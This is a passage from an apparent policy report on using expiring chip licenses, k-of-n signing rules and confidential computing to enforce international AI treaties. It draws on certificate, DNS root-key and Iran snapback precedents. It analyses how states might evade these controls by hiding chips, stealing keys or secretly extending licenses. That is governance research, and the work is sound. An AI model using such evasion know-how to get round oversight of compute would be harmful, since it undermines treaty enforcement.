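| What a lapse stops | Computing on the chip, apart from anything a baseline ruleset allows | One model on the servers that the issuer refuses |
| Who has to cooperate | Chipmakers, and every owner of existing chips | The model's developer, the makers of the protected hardware, and the authors of the approved program |
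| Who else suffers | Everyone whose work runs on the same chips | Everyone who relies on that model, including hospitals and schools |
| What an owner gains by breaking one device | One working chip | A copy of the model for any number of unrestricted chips |

A decryption license restricts the countries that receive a model but not the one that made it, because the developer has to encrypt the weights before sharing them and normally keeps a readable copy. Two countries that each train their own models could switch off each other's only if the models were trained inside protected hardware and no readable copy ever left it. Petrie and colleagues describe a rule of this kind, under which flexHEG devices could refuse to send any model trained with more than a set amount of computation to a device without the same protection.

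Hardware makers have to keep cooperating after the sale, at least in the key-broker system, where Intel verifies each machine's report. If Intel's service stopped responding, the broker could not release any keys, even if the issuer had approved it. A treaty body could avoid this by checking the reports itself, but it would still rely on the manufacturer to identify which devices are genuine.

Harack and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, which they call model-specific inference licensing. The hardware would run at full power only with a license for a particular package of model, code and settings. A leaked copy would be of little use on those chips because it would have no license. They expect such licenses to cover a *pod*, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips, more often than a single chip, since only small models fit on one. They are less sure that hardware could enforce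 a license for a particular package than a basic license. The combination also needs the same chip hardware as an ordinary chip license, which has not been built.

### Access that nobody can revoke

Some proposals use the same encryption and attestation to make access permanent. Petrie and colleagues use the term *controlled deployment* for letting a model run only on approved devices with its safeguards in place. In the version mentioned earlier, a leading developer can't revoke another state's access. That state could use the model privately but couldn't copy it, modify it or remove the safeguards.

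Guaranteed access to the leader's model is meant to make a large lead in AI less threatening. Petrie and colleagues worry that a state falling far behind might take military action before the gap becomes permanent. Guaranteed access would weaken that motive much more than revocable access would, because the leader would be most likely to cut off access in the kind of crisis the lagging state fears.

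Permanent access also has a drawback, which Petrie and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss workloads that devices would always allow. People may not learn how dangerous a model is until long after it comes out. With 24-hour releases, the issuer could withdraw a model within a day of discovering that it helps people build weapons. If access were irrevocable, the model would keep running until the devices wore out.

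The two arrangements differ little technically. A permanent version would leave out step 6. The authorities would also have to sign the model and its safeguards as a workload that the baseline ruleset always allows, because otherwise withholding a firmware update could still stop the model.

The receiving state can check which version it has been given. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a system for sharing an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that customizes a model. The adapter's owner releases the decryption key only after verifying the server, and the customer sends data only after verifying it separately. A state could likewise inspect the approved program's code for an instruction to erase the key and confirm that its servers run that code.

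Harack and colleagues sketch an even more permanent lock for mobile devices. An enclosure around the chip would have tiny physical irregularities that serve as the device's private key, so opening it would destroy the key. After installing one model, the owner would blow fuses that prevent the device from ever accepting another. They call the idea speculative, partly because ordinary wear might deform the enclosure and disable the device.

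### What companies sell now

Confidential computing on accelerators has improved quickly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reported that only Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered the H100 in confidential mode for production use. The H100 did not encrypt its main memory or its direct links to other accelerators. The next generation, Blackwell, was designed to encrypt both, but no cloud yet offered it in confidential mode. In August 2025, release notes from Nvidia (2025) still listed confidential computing on the Blackwell B200 for only one accelerator at a time.

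By mid-2026 Asad and Grunseid were running confidential computing across eight B200s with encrypted links between them. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* now lists the B200 and the newer B300 as supporting it across several accelerators, if all the accelerators in a server belong to one protected virtual machine. Ansari's April 2026 survey is therefore out of date in describing confidential computing as limited to single accelerators. Eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, enough to hold a model with more than a trillion weights at one byte each.

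The speed penalty is now small for running models. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1.5% with a large model on four accelerators and about 3% on eight. Standard software lost 30% to 40%, which they traced to avoidable settings and missing patches. Training on eight accelerators lost 10% to 13%, because the chips exchange much more data during training and must encrypt all of it.

Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the company's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, as a single security domain spanning a rack of 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors. The trade publication VentureBeat calls it the first rack-scale platform of its kind, and Nvidia says the system's chips are in full production.

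Confidential mode is harder to use across larger clusters. Asad and Grunseid explain that it blocks the direct transfers that normally carry data between accelerators in different servers, so the data has to take a slower route through each server's main processor. A new standard for connecting devices securely should eventually remove this detour, but the hardware they tested did not yet support it. *C8s* (2026) addresses a different part of the problem with a system that attests every machine in a cluster and connects the machines over encrypted links. An issuer could use something like it to release keys to hundreds of servers that each run a separate copy of a model. Training a frontier model inside protected hardware would be much harder, because thousands of accelerators have to exchange data constantly.

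Standard products already include the key-release step. In Nvidia's reference design, a key broker releases the model's decryption key into protected memory only after attestation succeeds. Nvidia's *Release Notes* record the design's first general release, for customers who want to protect models on infrastructure they don't trust. On 21 October 2026, Nvidia added Confidential Bare Metal, which lets frontier developers run protected models on other companies' dedicated servers, according to Sina News' *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). Dell and SpaceXAI use Nvidia's technology to protect private weights on business customers' premises. This is close to the treaty case because the recipient controls the building that holds the weights.

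These products may not be secure enough for a treaty. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed the security guarantees hold. Aarne and Petrie expect existing commercial designs to fall short for international use, partly because vendors cut back on security testing to release chips sooner.

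## How long a license lasts and who must sign it

An agreement that uses expiring licenses must specify how long each license lasts and how many parties must sign it. The length determines how much a party can still do after the others decide to refuse renewal. The signing rule determines how many parties must refuse to block a renewal, and how often renewals fail by accident.

### Adding up the exposure window

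The exposure window can be longer than a single license. It equals the time left on the current license, plus the length of any licenses the owner has stored, plus any *grace period* when the device keeps working after its license expires. A chip with three days left, a stored seven-day license and a four-day grace period can run for another 14 days, even though the issuer never signs a license for more than a week.

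Renewing early also lengthens the window. Suppose operators renew a seven-day license three days before it runs out, to leave time to fix problems. In Petrie's firmware design, a chip adds each new license to its remaining allowance, so it would have ten days left just after a renewal. If each new license replaced the old one instead, the chip would never have more than seven days left, but the operator would have to renew every four days.

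A grace period can matter more than the license itself. NVIDIA's *Licensing* covers software that lets virtual machines share an accelerator. If a licensed machine loses contact with the license server, it keeps running at full speed for seven days by default. A machine that never obtained a license runs at full speed for 20 minutes. After that, performance degrades until the machine obtains a license, then recovers immediately.

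If a treaty combined 24-hour licenses with a seven-day grace period, a party could run its chips for up to eight days after a refusal. Grace periods exist for owners who have lost their connection. But a device can't distinguish a lost connection from a refusal, so a refused party gets the extra week too.

All these windows assume chips running at full load, and could be longer for a party that slowed or idled its chips.

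### What a refused party could compute

Consider a country with 100,000 accelerators. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Assume that each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second. The second part of the flexHEG report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), puts an H100's peak at about twice that for 8-bit numbers, but training generally uses more precise and slower arithmetic. Chips also spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they average 35% of their peak speed. The whole fleet then does

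100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second,

which comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in one day and 4 × 10²⁵ in 14 days.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The country's chips would pass that threshold after 3.3 days. After the issuer had decided to stop it, the country could still do four times that amount of computing with a 14-day window, but less than a third of it with a one-day window.

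The table applies the same calculation to published license terms, with no stored licenses or grace period.

| Term | Where it comes from | Operations by 100,000 chips | Multiple of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Daily licenses in Petrie's 2025 design | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.3 |
| 6.8 days | Example license in Petrie's 2024 design | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 |
| 18 days | Shortest term that 100 spare fuses allow over five years | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 5.4 |
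| 1 month | First flexHEG firmware versions | 9.1 × 10²⁵ | 9.1 |
| 3 months | Later flexHEG firmware updates | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 27 |

Drafters could also start from a threshold and work out the longest window that keeps a party below it:

longest window = threshold ÷ (number of chips × speed × utilization).

A fleet of 10,000 chips takes 33 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, but a million chips take only about eight hours. A single license term would therefore be too long for the largest fleets or needlessly short for small ones. Petrie advises that licenses should last for days, but a license that long would let a million chips exceed 10²⁵ operations.

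Refusing renewal can't enforce lower thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition of states approve and monitor training runs above 10²² operations. The 100,000 chips would do that much in less than five minutes, before a refused renewal could stop them. Enforcement would therefore depend on inspectors or on rules that the chip itself checks.

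These figures count only additional computing, and a party may already have finished part of a run. If a secret training run had reached 9 × 10²⁴ operations when the other parties discovered it, it would pass the EU threshold in about eight more hours. A party that already has a dangerous model can also use it for the whole window without training anything. Since better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same computing, a window that seems safe today may be too long in a few years.

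### When a license lapses by accident

The main reason for longer terms is the risk of *accidental lapse*, when a license runs out even though the issuer was willing to renew it. Shorter licenses need more renewals, and any renewal can fail. If each has a 0.1% chance of failing, independently of the others, a chip on three-month licenses has a 0.4% chance of at least one lapse in a year, compared with 31% for a chip on daily licenses.

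Such lapses already happen with certificates, which are signed files that prove the identity of a website or a piece of software. Programs reject a certificate after its expiry date. At 4:30 a.m. on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired inside software that Ericsson had supplied to the British mobile operator O2, and the software failed. The outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, according to the regulator Ofcom's *O2 network outage* (2019). *Expired certificates to blame in O2 outage* (Daffron and Quantrill, 2018) reports that more than 11 countries were affected, including Japan.

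O2's incident team started work within 20 minutes, but finding a fix took about 12 hours. Engineers then restored service in stages to avoid overloading the network. Ofcom concluded that O2 had not broken any rules. The certificate was part of the software's code, and nobody had told O2 about it before it expired.

The owner of a licensed chip would know about the license, so this oversight is unlikely to recur, but some of the other problems could. The expiry date was in the software itself, so it took effect everywhere at once. An issuer that wants the shortest exposure window would also give every device the same deadline, and a fault in the renewal system would then stop them all together. With staggered deadlines, the first few chips to stop would warn the operator while the rest kept running, but the last chip would take longer to stop after a refusal.

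Recovery time depends on what has failed. If a renewal file is late, the chip can resume as soon as the file arrives. If the fault is in the software that checks licenses, engineers first have to find it, as they did at O2. A one-day grace period would have covered O2's entire outage.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds that short terms burden operators with frequent renewals. It suggests delivering licenses through data diodes, network links that physically carry data in only one direction. A secure data center could then receive licenses automatically without any risk of data leaving by the same link. This would suit Petrie's firmware design, but not designs in which the chip must send out a nonce before each renewal.

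### What shorter certificates show

The companies that run the web's certificate system have decided that shorter terms are worth the trouble. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, an industry group of certificate issuers and browser makers, approved *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which cuts the maximum life of a website certificate from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five issuers voted in favor and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted in favor.

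According to Richard Hicks' *47 day certificates*, the maximum lifespan of a TLS certificate has been 200 days since 15 March 2026 and will drop to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Some organizations will move faster. UW–Madison's *Lifespan reduction for TLS certificates* (2025) gives a limit of 90 days from 31 December 2026, because the certificate service CertiNext is adopting Google Chrome's policies.

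The forum's reasoning resembles the argument for building an off-switch out of an expiring license. An issuer can revoke a certificate early, but a browser learns of this only by querying a status service, and those queries are slow and often fail. A browser can check an expiry date without outside help, and the ballot describes the enforcement of these dates as "incredibly reliable". The forum also argues that the facts in a certificate go out of date, so the ballot lets an issuer rely on an earlier check of who controls a website for only 10 days, down from 398. Frequent renewal of chip licenses would similarly give an issuer regular chances to recheck who has the chips and where they are.

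Shorter terms also push organizations to automate renewal. Existing rules require issuers to revoke certain faulty certificates within 24 hours, so websites should always have been able to replace a certificate in a day, but the forum acknowledges that many were not ready to do so. The first version of its rules allowed certificates to last 60 months. The forum has lowered that limit gradually, and it gave organizations almost four years' notice of the final step.

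An AI agreement could likewise begin with long licenses and shorten them once renewal became routine. Aarne and Petrie propose nearly the opposite for flexHEG firmware. The first versions would last perhaps one month, so that everyone installs fixes quickly, and later versions about three months, once the firmware is stable. They would shorten the period again if AI developed so fast that the rules needed frequent changes. The approaches differ because the web's administrators feared disrupting sites that were not ready, whereas Aarne and Petrie want to correct early mistakes in the device. A new licensing system would face both problems in its first year, when its software had the most bugs and its operators the least practice.

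Certificates are also an imperfect guide because browsers accept them from many issuers. A website turned away by one issuer can go to another, so no issuer can switch off a site by refusing to renew its certificate. The same arrangement means that a mistake or lost key at any one issuer can enable an impostor. A treaty would have to balance the risk of one signer blocking a license against the risk of one signer wrongly granting it.

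### Counting signatures

Under a *k*-of-*n* signing rule, a license is valid only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives a short program for checking such a rule on firmware updates. The device skips signatures from unknown or repeated signers, tests each of the others against the signer's public key, and accepts the update once it has counted *k* valid signatures. A device could check licenses the same way.

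If a license needs signatures from k of n parties, n − k + 1 refusals will block a renewal. To forge a license, an attacker needs k signatures, obtained by stealing keys or by bribing or coercing the people who hold them. In his 2024 paper, Petrie suggests requiring two-thirds of the approved regulators to sign, as protection against key theft. With six regulators, a thief would need four keys, and three regulators could block a renewal. Raising k makes forgery harder but lets fewer regulators block a renewal.

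The same rule determines how often a renewal fails by accident. Suppose there are five signers and each is reachable 99% of the time. If all five must sign, the chance of success is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, so 4.9% of renewals fail. If three are enough, a renewal fails only when at least three signers are unreachable at once. The chance of that is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001,

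or about 0.001%.

| Rule | Refusals that block a renewal | Signers an attacker must compromise | Chance that a renewal fails by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 in 20 million |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 in 100,000 (0.001%) |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 in 20 (4.9%) |

Shorter licenses increase these risks because they need more renewals. Under a 5-of-5 rule, an operator would miss two or three renewals a year with weekly licenses and about 18 with daily ones. If the operator can try on three different days before the license runs out, the chance that all three attempts fail drops to 0.049³, or about 0.012%. But the operator then has to start renewing days in advance, which either lengthens the exposure window or makes renewals more frequent.

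These figures assume that signers become unreachable independently. A war, a cyberattack or a pandemic could make several unreachable at once, and the chance of accidental failure would then be much higher than the table shows.

#### How the internet's root key holders coped with 2020

The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, has long combined expiring signatures with a k-of-n rule. It depends on signatures made with a root key, and a small group meets every quarter in a secure facility in California or Virginia to produce the next batch. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to activate the devices that hold the key. The officers must come from separate organizations with no ties to the three bodies that run the system.

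The administrators overlap consecutive signatures to guard against lapses. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) reports that each batch covers nine periods of about ten days and that the overlap is at least five days.

The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020), however, reports that a malfunctioning safe blocked one ceremony and the pandemic then disrupted the next. Travel restrictions affected key holders in many places at once, a kind of shared failure that the arithmetic above leaves out.

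ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* (2020) explains that the administrators responded by deciding to produce and store nine months of signatures instead of three, so that they would not have to meet again that year. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) confirms that the April session covered three quarters. The administrators also relaxed the separation between signers. Four of the outside key holders transferred their credentials to IANA staff, who acted in their place (Kühne 2020). Under the current rule, three credentials would be enough to activate the key. ICANN streamed the ceremony online so that outsiders could watch the staff.

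The administrators kept the signatures from lapsing by tripling the stored supply and temporarily giving up much of the signers' independence. In an AI agreement, tripling the stored supply of licenses would triple the exposure window, and reducing the signers' independence could let one organization issue licenses alone. Rival states would probably find it much harder to agree on such measures than the internet's administrators did, so they would need to settle in advance who could extend licenses in an emergency, and for how long.

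### When the party being refused is also a signer

If the violator is one of the signers, it will sign for its own chips, so all the refusals must come from the other signers. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three of the other four must refuse, so a violator with two loyal allies can still get its licenses signed. Under a 4-of-5 rule, refusals from two of the other four are enough.

Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a license signed by any one of several major states as a protection against abuse, since disabling anyone's chips would then take agreement among all the signers. This rule would work against smugglers, criminal groups, and states that no signer wanted to help. But it couldn't enforce limits between the signers themselves, because each could license itself indefinitely and keep its allies' chips running too.

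If all must sign, any one signer could block everyone else's licenses, whether to enforce the agreement or for political pressure. Licenses would also be blocked, unintentionally, if a signer's office were unreachable.

An agreement between only two states can require either one signature or both. If one is enough, each state can license itself. If both are required, each can switch off the other by refusing to sign. Adding a third signer allows a 2-of-3 rule, under which neither rival can stop the other without the third party's support, but this gives the third party great influence over both. Aarne and Petrie see a similar difficulty with three major blocs, where any two could make demands of the third.

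Drafters could also choose not to count a party's signature on its own license. With five members, a license for one member's chips might need signatures from three of the other four. Two refusals would then stop the chips, instead of the three needed under the ordinary 3-of-5 rule.

Aarne and Petrie consider giving some states more votes than others, and giving votes to large companies. They write that when a new rule needs k of n votes, a major state would need at least n − k votes to block it alone, but the correct number is n − k + 1. With five votes and a threshold of three, a state with two votes could not block a rule, because the other three votes would be enough to pass it.

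They expect every major state to insist on enough votes to block changes by itself, so in practice the voting system would require all the major powers to agree. They suggest that smaller states could act together as one signer, which would give them a stake without adding many more vetoes.

A signer also cannot easily prove that it has *not* signed something. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that this would probably require evidence from every device that holds the signer's private key. Under a 1-of-n rule, a state could therefore secretly license hidden chips, and its partners might be unable to tell from the signing records. If a license required two or more signatures, the state would need another signer's help.

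### Separate rules for changes and extensions

Refusing a chip license can affect one party alone, because each license names a particular chip or is issued in response to that chip's nonce. In a flexHEG agreement, however, the same firmware update goes to every device, so if a signer blocks it and the current version expires, everyone's chips lock, including the signer's own.

Aarne and Petrie therefore require more signatures to change the rules than to extend them. In their basic design, every member of a small group of major states or blocs must sign each new update. An onboard clock counts down each update's lifetime. If the signers can't agree on a new version, a smaller number, such as a majority, can extend the current one. One member could then block a change to the rules but could not shut down everyone's chips by withholding its signature.

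A new rule has to satisfy whichever signer is least worried about the risk. Adding signers strengthens the protection against abuse, but it also makes the least worried signer harder to satisfy and slows decisions, which could be a serious problem when the technology is changing quickly.

If one signature is enough to extend a license, a state could agree to a stricter update in public, then secretly sign an extension of the old version and keep using it in some of its data centers. The devices there couldn't detect that a newer version existed. Requiring a majority of signatures makes this harder but lets a smaller group block extensions and lock everyone's chips.

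Aarne and Petrie suggest two more defenses. Chips could use attestation to report which version they are running, although a state might claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit. Each signer's private key could also be kept inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two versions for overlapping periods. They leave the details of the second idea to further research.

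Licenses can also be used to require firmware updates. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a license that specifies the oldest firmware version it will work with. A chip running anything older would stop until its owner installed an update. An owner could ignore a new rule only until the current license expired, which would be at most three months with a three-month license.

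The same document proposes requiring more signatures for some updates than for others. A change to the whole system might need a supermajority, while adjusting a number within an agreed range might need fewer signatures. An update can also change who may sign and how many signatures future updates require. If an ordinary majority could make that change, it could remove the minority's signing rights. Changing the signing rule would therefore have to require at least as many signatures as the strictest requirement the rule is meant to protect.

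Petrie's design with thousands of locks lacks this flexibility, because the public keys wired into its circuits can't change after the chip leaves the factory. If a signing state split in two or left the agreement, the chips would keep accepting its key for as long as they lasted. The parties might get around this by splitting a single private key among themselves and issuing new shares when the membership changed.

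### Restrictions that lapse to open

In all these arrangements, a chip stops or can't be updated if the signers do nothing. Petrie and colleagues also describe a *binding commitment*, which works the opposite way. The owner commits a group of flexHEG devices to a set of rules for a fixed period, during which nobody, including the owner, can remove the rules. Each device can prove to other countries that it is under the commitment. If the owner doesn't renew it, the chips work without restrictions once the period ends.

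Two rivals could agree to make matching commitments. Neither would want to bind all its chips before the other had bound any, so Petrie and colleagues suggest that they take turns, committing a portion of their devices at a time. They also suggest that both sides promise to renew well before the old commitment expires. If each commitment lasted a year and renewal was due after nine months, a state that planned to leave would reveal this by failing to renew, three months before its commitment expired.

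Arms control treaties also expire. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the closest precedent for an agreement limiting AI may be START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. It had a 15-year term with a possible five-year extension, and a party could withdraw on six months' notice. The United States and Russia extended a later treaty, New START, for five years shortly before it was due to expire, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023. When such a treaty expires, its limits end but each side's missiles still work.

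Under an expiring license, a party that wants to keep its chips running must repeatedly get the issuer's consent. Under a binding commitment that has an end date, the party that wants the limits to continue must persuade the other to renew, while a state that wants to leave only has to wait. Shorter chip licenses therefore give the issuer more control, whereas longer commitments hold the parties more firmly.

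Binding commitments avoid several of the problems described above. They don't need a foreign signature, so no other state can use them to turn off a country's chips, and a broken connection can't stop a hospital's computers. If an owner forgets to renew, the restrictions lapse but the chips keep working, and other countries can see this and ask for a new commitment. But if a state breaks a part of the agreement that the devices can't check, other countries can't respond through the hardware and would have to rely on diplomatic and economic pressure.

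A baseline ruleset is a middle option between the two arrangements because a lapsed device keeps only some of its uses. Aarne and Petrie think that if the baseline covered most uses other than AI research and development, a missed deadline would do much less damage, so the agreement might not need a separate way of extending old rules. States might also be more willing to accept majority voting, since a country that rejected a new rule could let its update expire and continue with the baseline. But they consider a baseline too difficult for early flexHEG devices, and they doubt that major states would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

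They also raise the possibility of treating research and deployment chips differently. Chips for developing new models would stop unless every major power agreed, while chips that serve existing models would fall back to the baseline. A disagreement would then halt frontier development but leave everyday services running. For this to work, the baseline would have to prevent deployment chips from being used for research from the start, because there would be no reliable way to close loopholes later.

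## What refusing renewal adds to treaty enforcement

When a country breaks an arms treaty, its weapons and factories usually keep working while the other parties decide what to do. With expiring licenses, the violator's chips would stop working when their licenses ran out unless the other parties renewed them. This could make the response faster and harder for the violator to block, though it would do little to help detect violations.

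### From suspicion to stopped chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a full draft treaty with deadlines, so it shows how long enforcement might take without licenses. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Suppose the United States suspects that a data center in another member country is carrying out such a run. Enforcement would go like this:

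1. The United States notifies the country, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain.
2. If the explanation is unconvincing, the United States asks the Executive Council for an inspection. The United States and China are the council's only initial members, and both must agree. The suspected country must then admit inspectors within 24 hours.
3. The council decides, again by consensus, whether the country broke the agreement.
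4. The council can order extra monitoring, demand that the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions," which range from cyberattacks to military strikes. Sanctions and similar pressure normally come before force.

These deadlines are short by treaty standards. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for the complaint procedure, allows ten days for an explanation. Even so, inspectors might not get in for six days, and steps 3 and 4 have no deadline. Under the earlier assumptions, a fleet of 100,000 chips could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations in six days, or 18 times the draft's limit. Even after step 4, the chips would keep running unless the country obeyed or someone forced it to.

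Licenses would change the later steps more than the early ones:

| Stage | Without licenses, under the US–China draft | With chip licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a violation | Satellites, whistleblowers, inspections | The same |
| Attributing it | Show which state is responsible | Show which chips to refuse |
| Deciding | The United States and China must agree; no deadline | Each signer decides for itself whether to keep signing |
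| Taking effect | Countries apply sanctions and wait for the violator to give in | Chips stop when their allowance runs out |
| How a violator can resist | Keep the hardware and endure the sanctions | Break the lock, steal signing keys, or use chips without a license check |

Licenses can make attribution easier. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state has to know who controls which devices before it can retaliate against someone. An issuer that learns of a stolen shipment can refuse licenses for those chips without knowing who has them. If the evidence is a satellite image of a building, however, the issuer needs a record of which chips are inside. The US–China draft would require members to keep such a record, listing each chip cluster's location and available serial numbers, and to update it at least every 90 days.

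A signer could also stop signing licenses before anyone had proved a violation. If licenses lasted a day and the signer stopped on the day of the complaint, the chips could shut down before the end of the 36 hours that the suspected country has to acknowledge the complaint. If licenses lasted a month, the inspection might be over before the chips stopped, giving the country time to clear itself first.

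### Who needs the votes

A UN Security Council sanctions resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, so one permanent member can shield a violator from sanctions. If renewing a violator's chip license required the same vote, a veto or a failure to reach nine votes would stop the violator's chips instead of blocking sanctions.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of control to payroll tax. An employer withholds the tax before paying the employee, whereas a tax office that discovers an underpayment has to recover money the taxpayer already has. The paper groups chip licensing with withholding, and groups fines and the seizure of illicit chips with collecting back taxes.

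Automatic signing could undo much of this change. Petrie's design with thousands of locks would require it, and Al Ramiah and colleagues expect that approvals could be automatic under normal conditions. If each signer's software keeps signing until an official turns it off, the license renews when officials do nothing. A government could still refuse without asking anyone's permission, but an undecided or distracted government would go on signing.

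Inaction would stop the chips only if the approval behind the software also expired. For example, each signing government might have to reapprove its list of permitted data centers every 90 days, and the software would stop signing for any data center left off the list. The drawback is that missing the deadline through carelessness would also count as refusing renewal.

### The snapback on Iran

The closest legal precedent is the "snapback" in Security Council resolution 2231. The Council adopted it in July 2015 to endorse a deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. Reimposing UN sanctions would normally have taken a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed. Under the snapback, the Council would instead vote on whether to continue the relief, so a veto would bring the sanctions back.

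Any participant in the deal could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution *continuing* the sanctions relief. If it passed none, because of a veto or for any other reason, the old sanctions returned automatically, so no member could veto their return.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their notification on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran restored inspectors' access, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September, the Council voted on a resolution to continue sanctions relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported it, nine members voted against and two abstained. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same vote on 26 September. The sanctions returned the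 next evening, New York time.

The reversed vote worked as its drafters intended. Either Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions, but to keep the sanctions relief in place they needed nine votes and got four. The relief did not expire on its own, however, so it continued until a participant started the 30-day countdown. Licenses that software keeps signing until a government intervenes would work in much the same way.

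Iran openly exceeded the deal's enrichment limits in July 2019, and the three European governments began the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020. They then waited more than five years to start that clock by using the snapback, when their power to use it was close to expiring, on 18 October 2025. Changing the default removed the veto, but it did not make the governments more willing to act. An issuer of chip licenses could hesitate for the same reasons, such as hope that talks will succeed or fear of how the other side will respond.

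The snapback also depended on other countries to enforce it. Russia and China rejected the European notification as invalid and refused to recognize the restored sanctions. A lapsed chip license would not need their cooperation, because the chip would stop working on its own. Sanctions also punish a nuclear program without shutting it down. Israel and the United States had already bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, which the US–China draft lists among its precedents for protective actions.

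An earlier attempt to use the snapback had failed because of a dispute over who was entitled to use it. The United States left the deal in 2018 but tried to restore the sanctions in August 2020, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant. Most of the Council disagreed, and the attempt had no effect at the UN. A chip checks only whether the signatures are valid. If a state left an AI agreement and the chips still required its signature, it could stop them by refusing to sign, even if the other members thought it had no right to refuse.

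### Proof, built-in rules and discretion

Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of comprehensive agreement based on flexHEG devices, and they treat licenses as a possible addition to either.

In a *verification-based agreement*, the devices prove what their owners are doing but don't restrict them. If a state violates the limits or stops providing proof, other states retaliate by ordinary means, which could include abandoning the limits themselves. Aarne and Petrie think such an agreement would probably be more stable, since the others can respond as soon as they detect cheating. But the actors most likely to misuse AI are also the least likely to care about sanctions.

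In a *ruleset-based agreement*, the devices block forbidden work, which might include training a model above a certain size that hasn't passed safety checks. No state could leave suddenly, because none could rewrite the rules alone. A state with its own chip factories could leave gradually by making chips without the devices, but the others would have time to react.

It is difficult to write the rules as a program that can recognize dangerous computing. Aarne and Petrie give the example of using a model to find weaknesses in a computer system, which helps both defenders and attackers. The computation is the same in both cases, so a rule on the chip can't separate the two. They suggest banning some kinds of training outright and expecting states to share safety test results for others.

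Licenses are a *discretionary* mechanism, meaning that an authority can restrict a particular user's chips based on information the chips don't have. Suppose a state's existing chips follow every built-in rule, but the state bars inspectors from a factory where it may be making unrestricted chips. The built-in rules would not detect this. The other parties could still refuse to renew the existing chips' licenses until the state let the inspectors in.

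This discretion can also be abused. The location checks described earlier give a narrower power. Aarne and Petrie point out that whoever runs the servers can decide where chips work but can't treat one owner's chips differently from another's in the same place. Such checks would help against smuggling, but not against a state that broke the agreement using chips that stayed in their registered location.

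### Chips that a state reports lost

In a verification-based agreement, a government could secretly move some of its chips to a hidden data center and report them lost or stolen. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem." The excuse is believable only if some chips really go missing, so better tracking would weaken it.

A small loss can matter. If a country with a million chips reported 2% of them missing, those 20,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than two days, under the same assumptions as before. The other parties would have to decide whether to punish a country that might be telling the truth about the loss.

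When a country's chips go missing, the other parties have an easier choice, because they can refuse to renew the licenses for those chips. If the chips really are lost, the refusal doesn't affect the country. If it has hidden them, it can't object without admitting that it still has them. Aarne and Petrie suggest this as a way to rebuild confidence after a genuine loss. It may be the best use of refusal in a treaty, because nobody has to prove a violation or accuse anyone. The parties could apply the same rule to chips found away from their registered location.

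Refusing to renew licenses for a country's missing chips works only if the signing rule stops the country from licensing them itself. Even then, the chips could use up their remaining allowance, and their owner could work on breaking the locks in private.

### What the treaty proposals provide

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three include offline licensing: those by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart. They record kill switches in four: the US–China draft, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), and Scher and Thiergart's proposal. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is not among the eight. It shares much of its text with the US–China draft but differs on who decides.

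The labels cover quite different arrangements, and none of the proposals is a finished design for treaty licensing.

| Proposal | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | A national regulator or treaty body gives each chip a quota of computing and can refuse to renew it |
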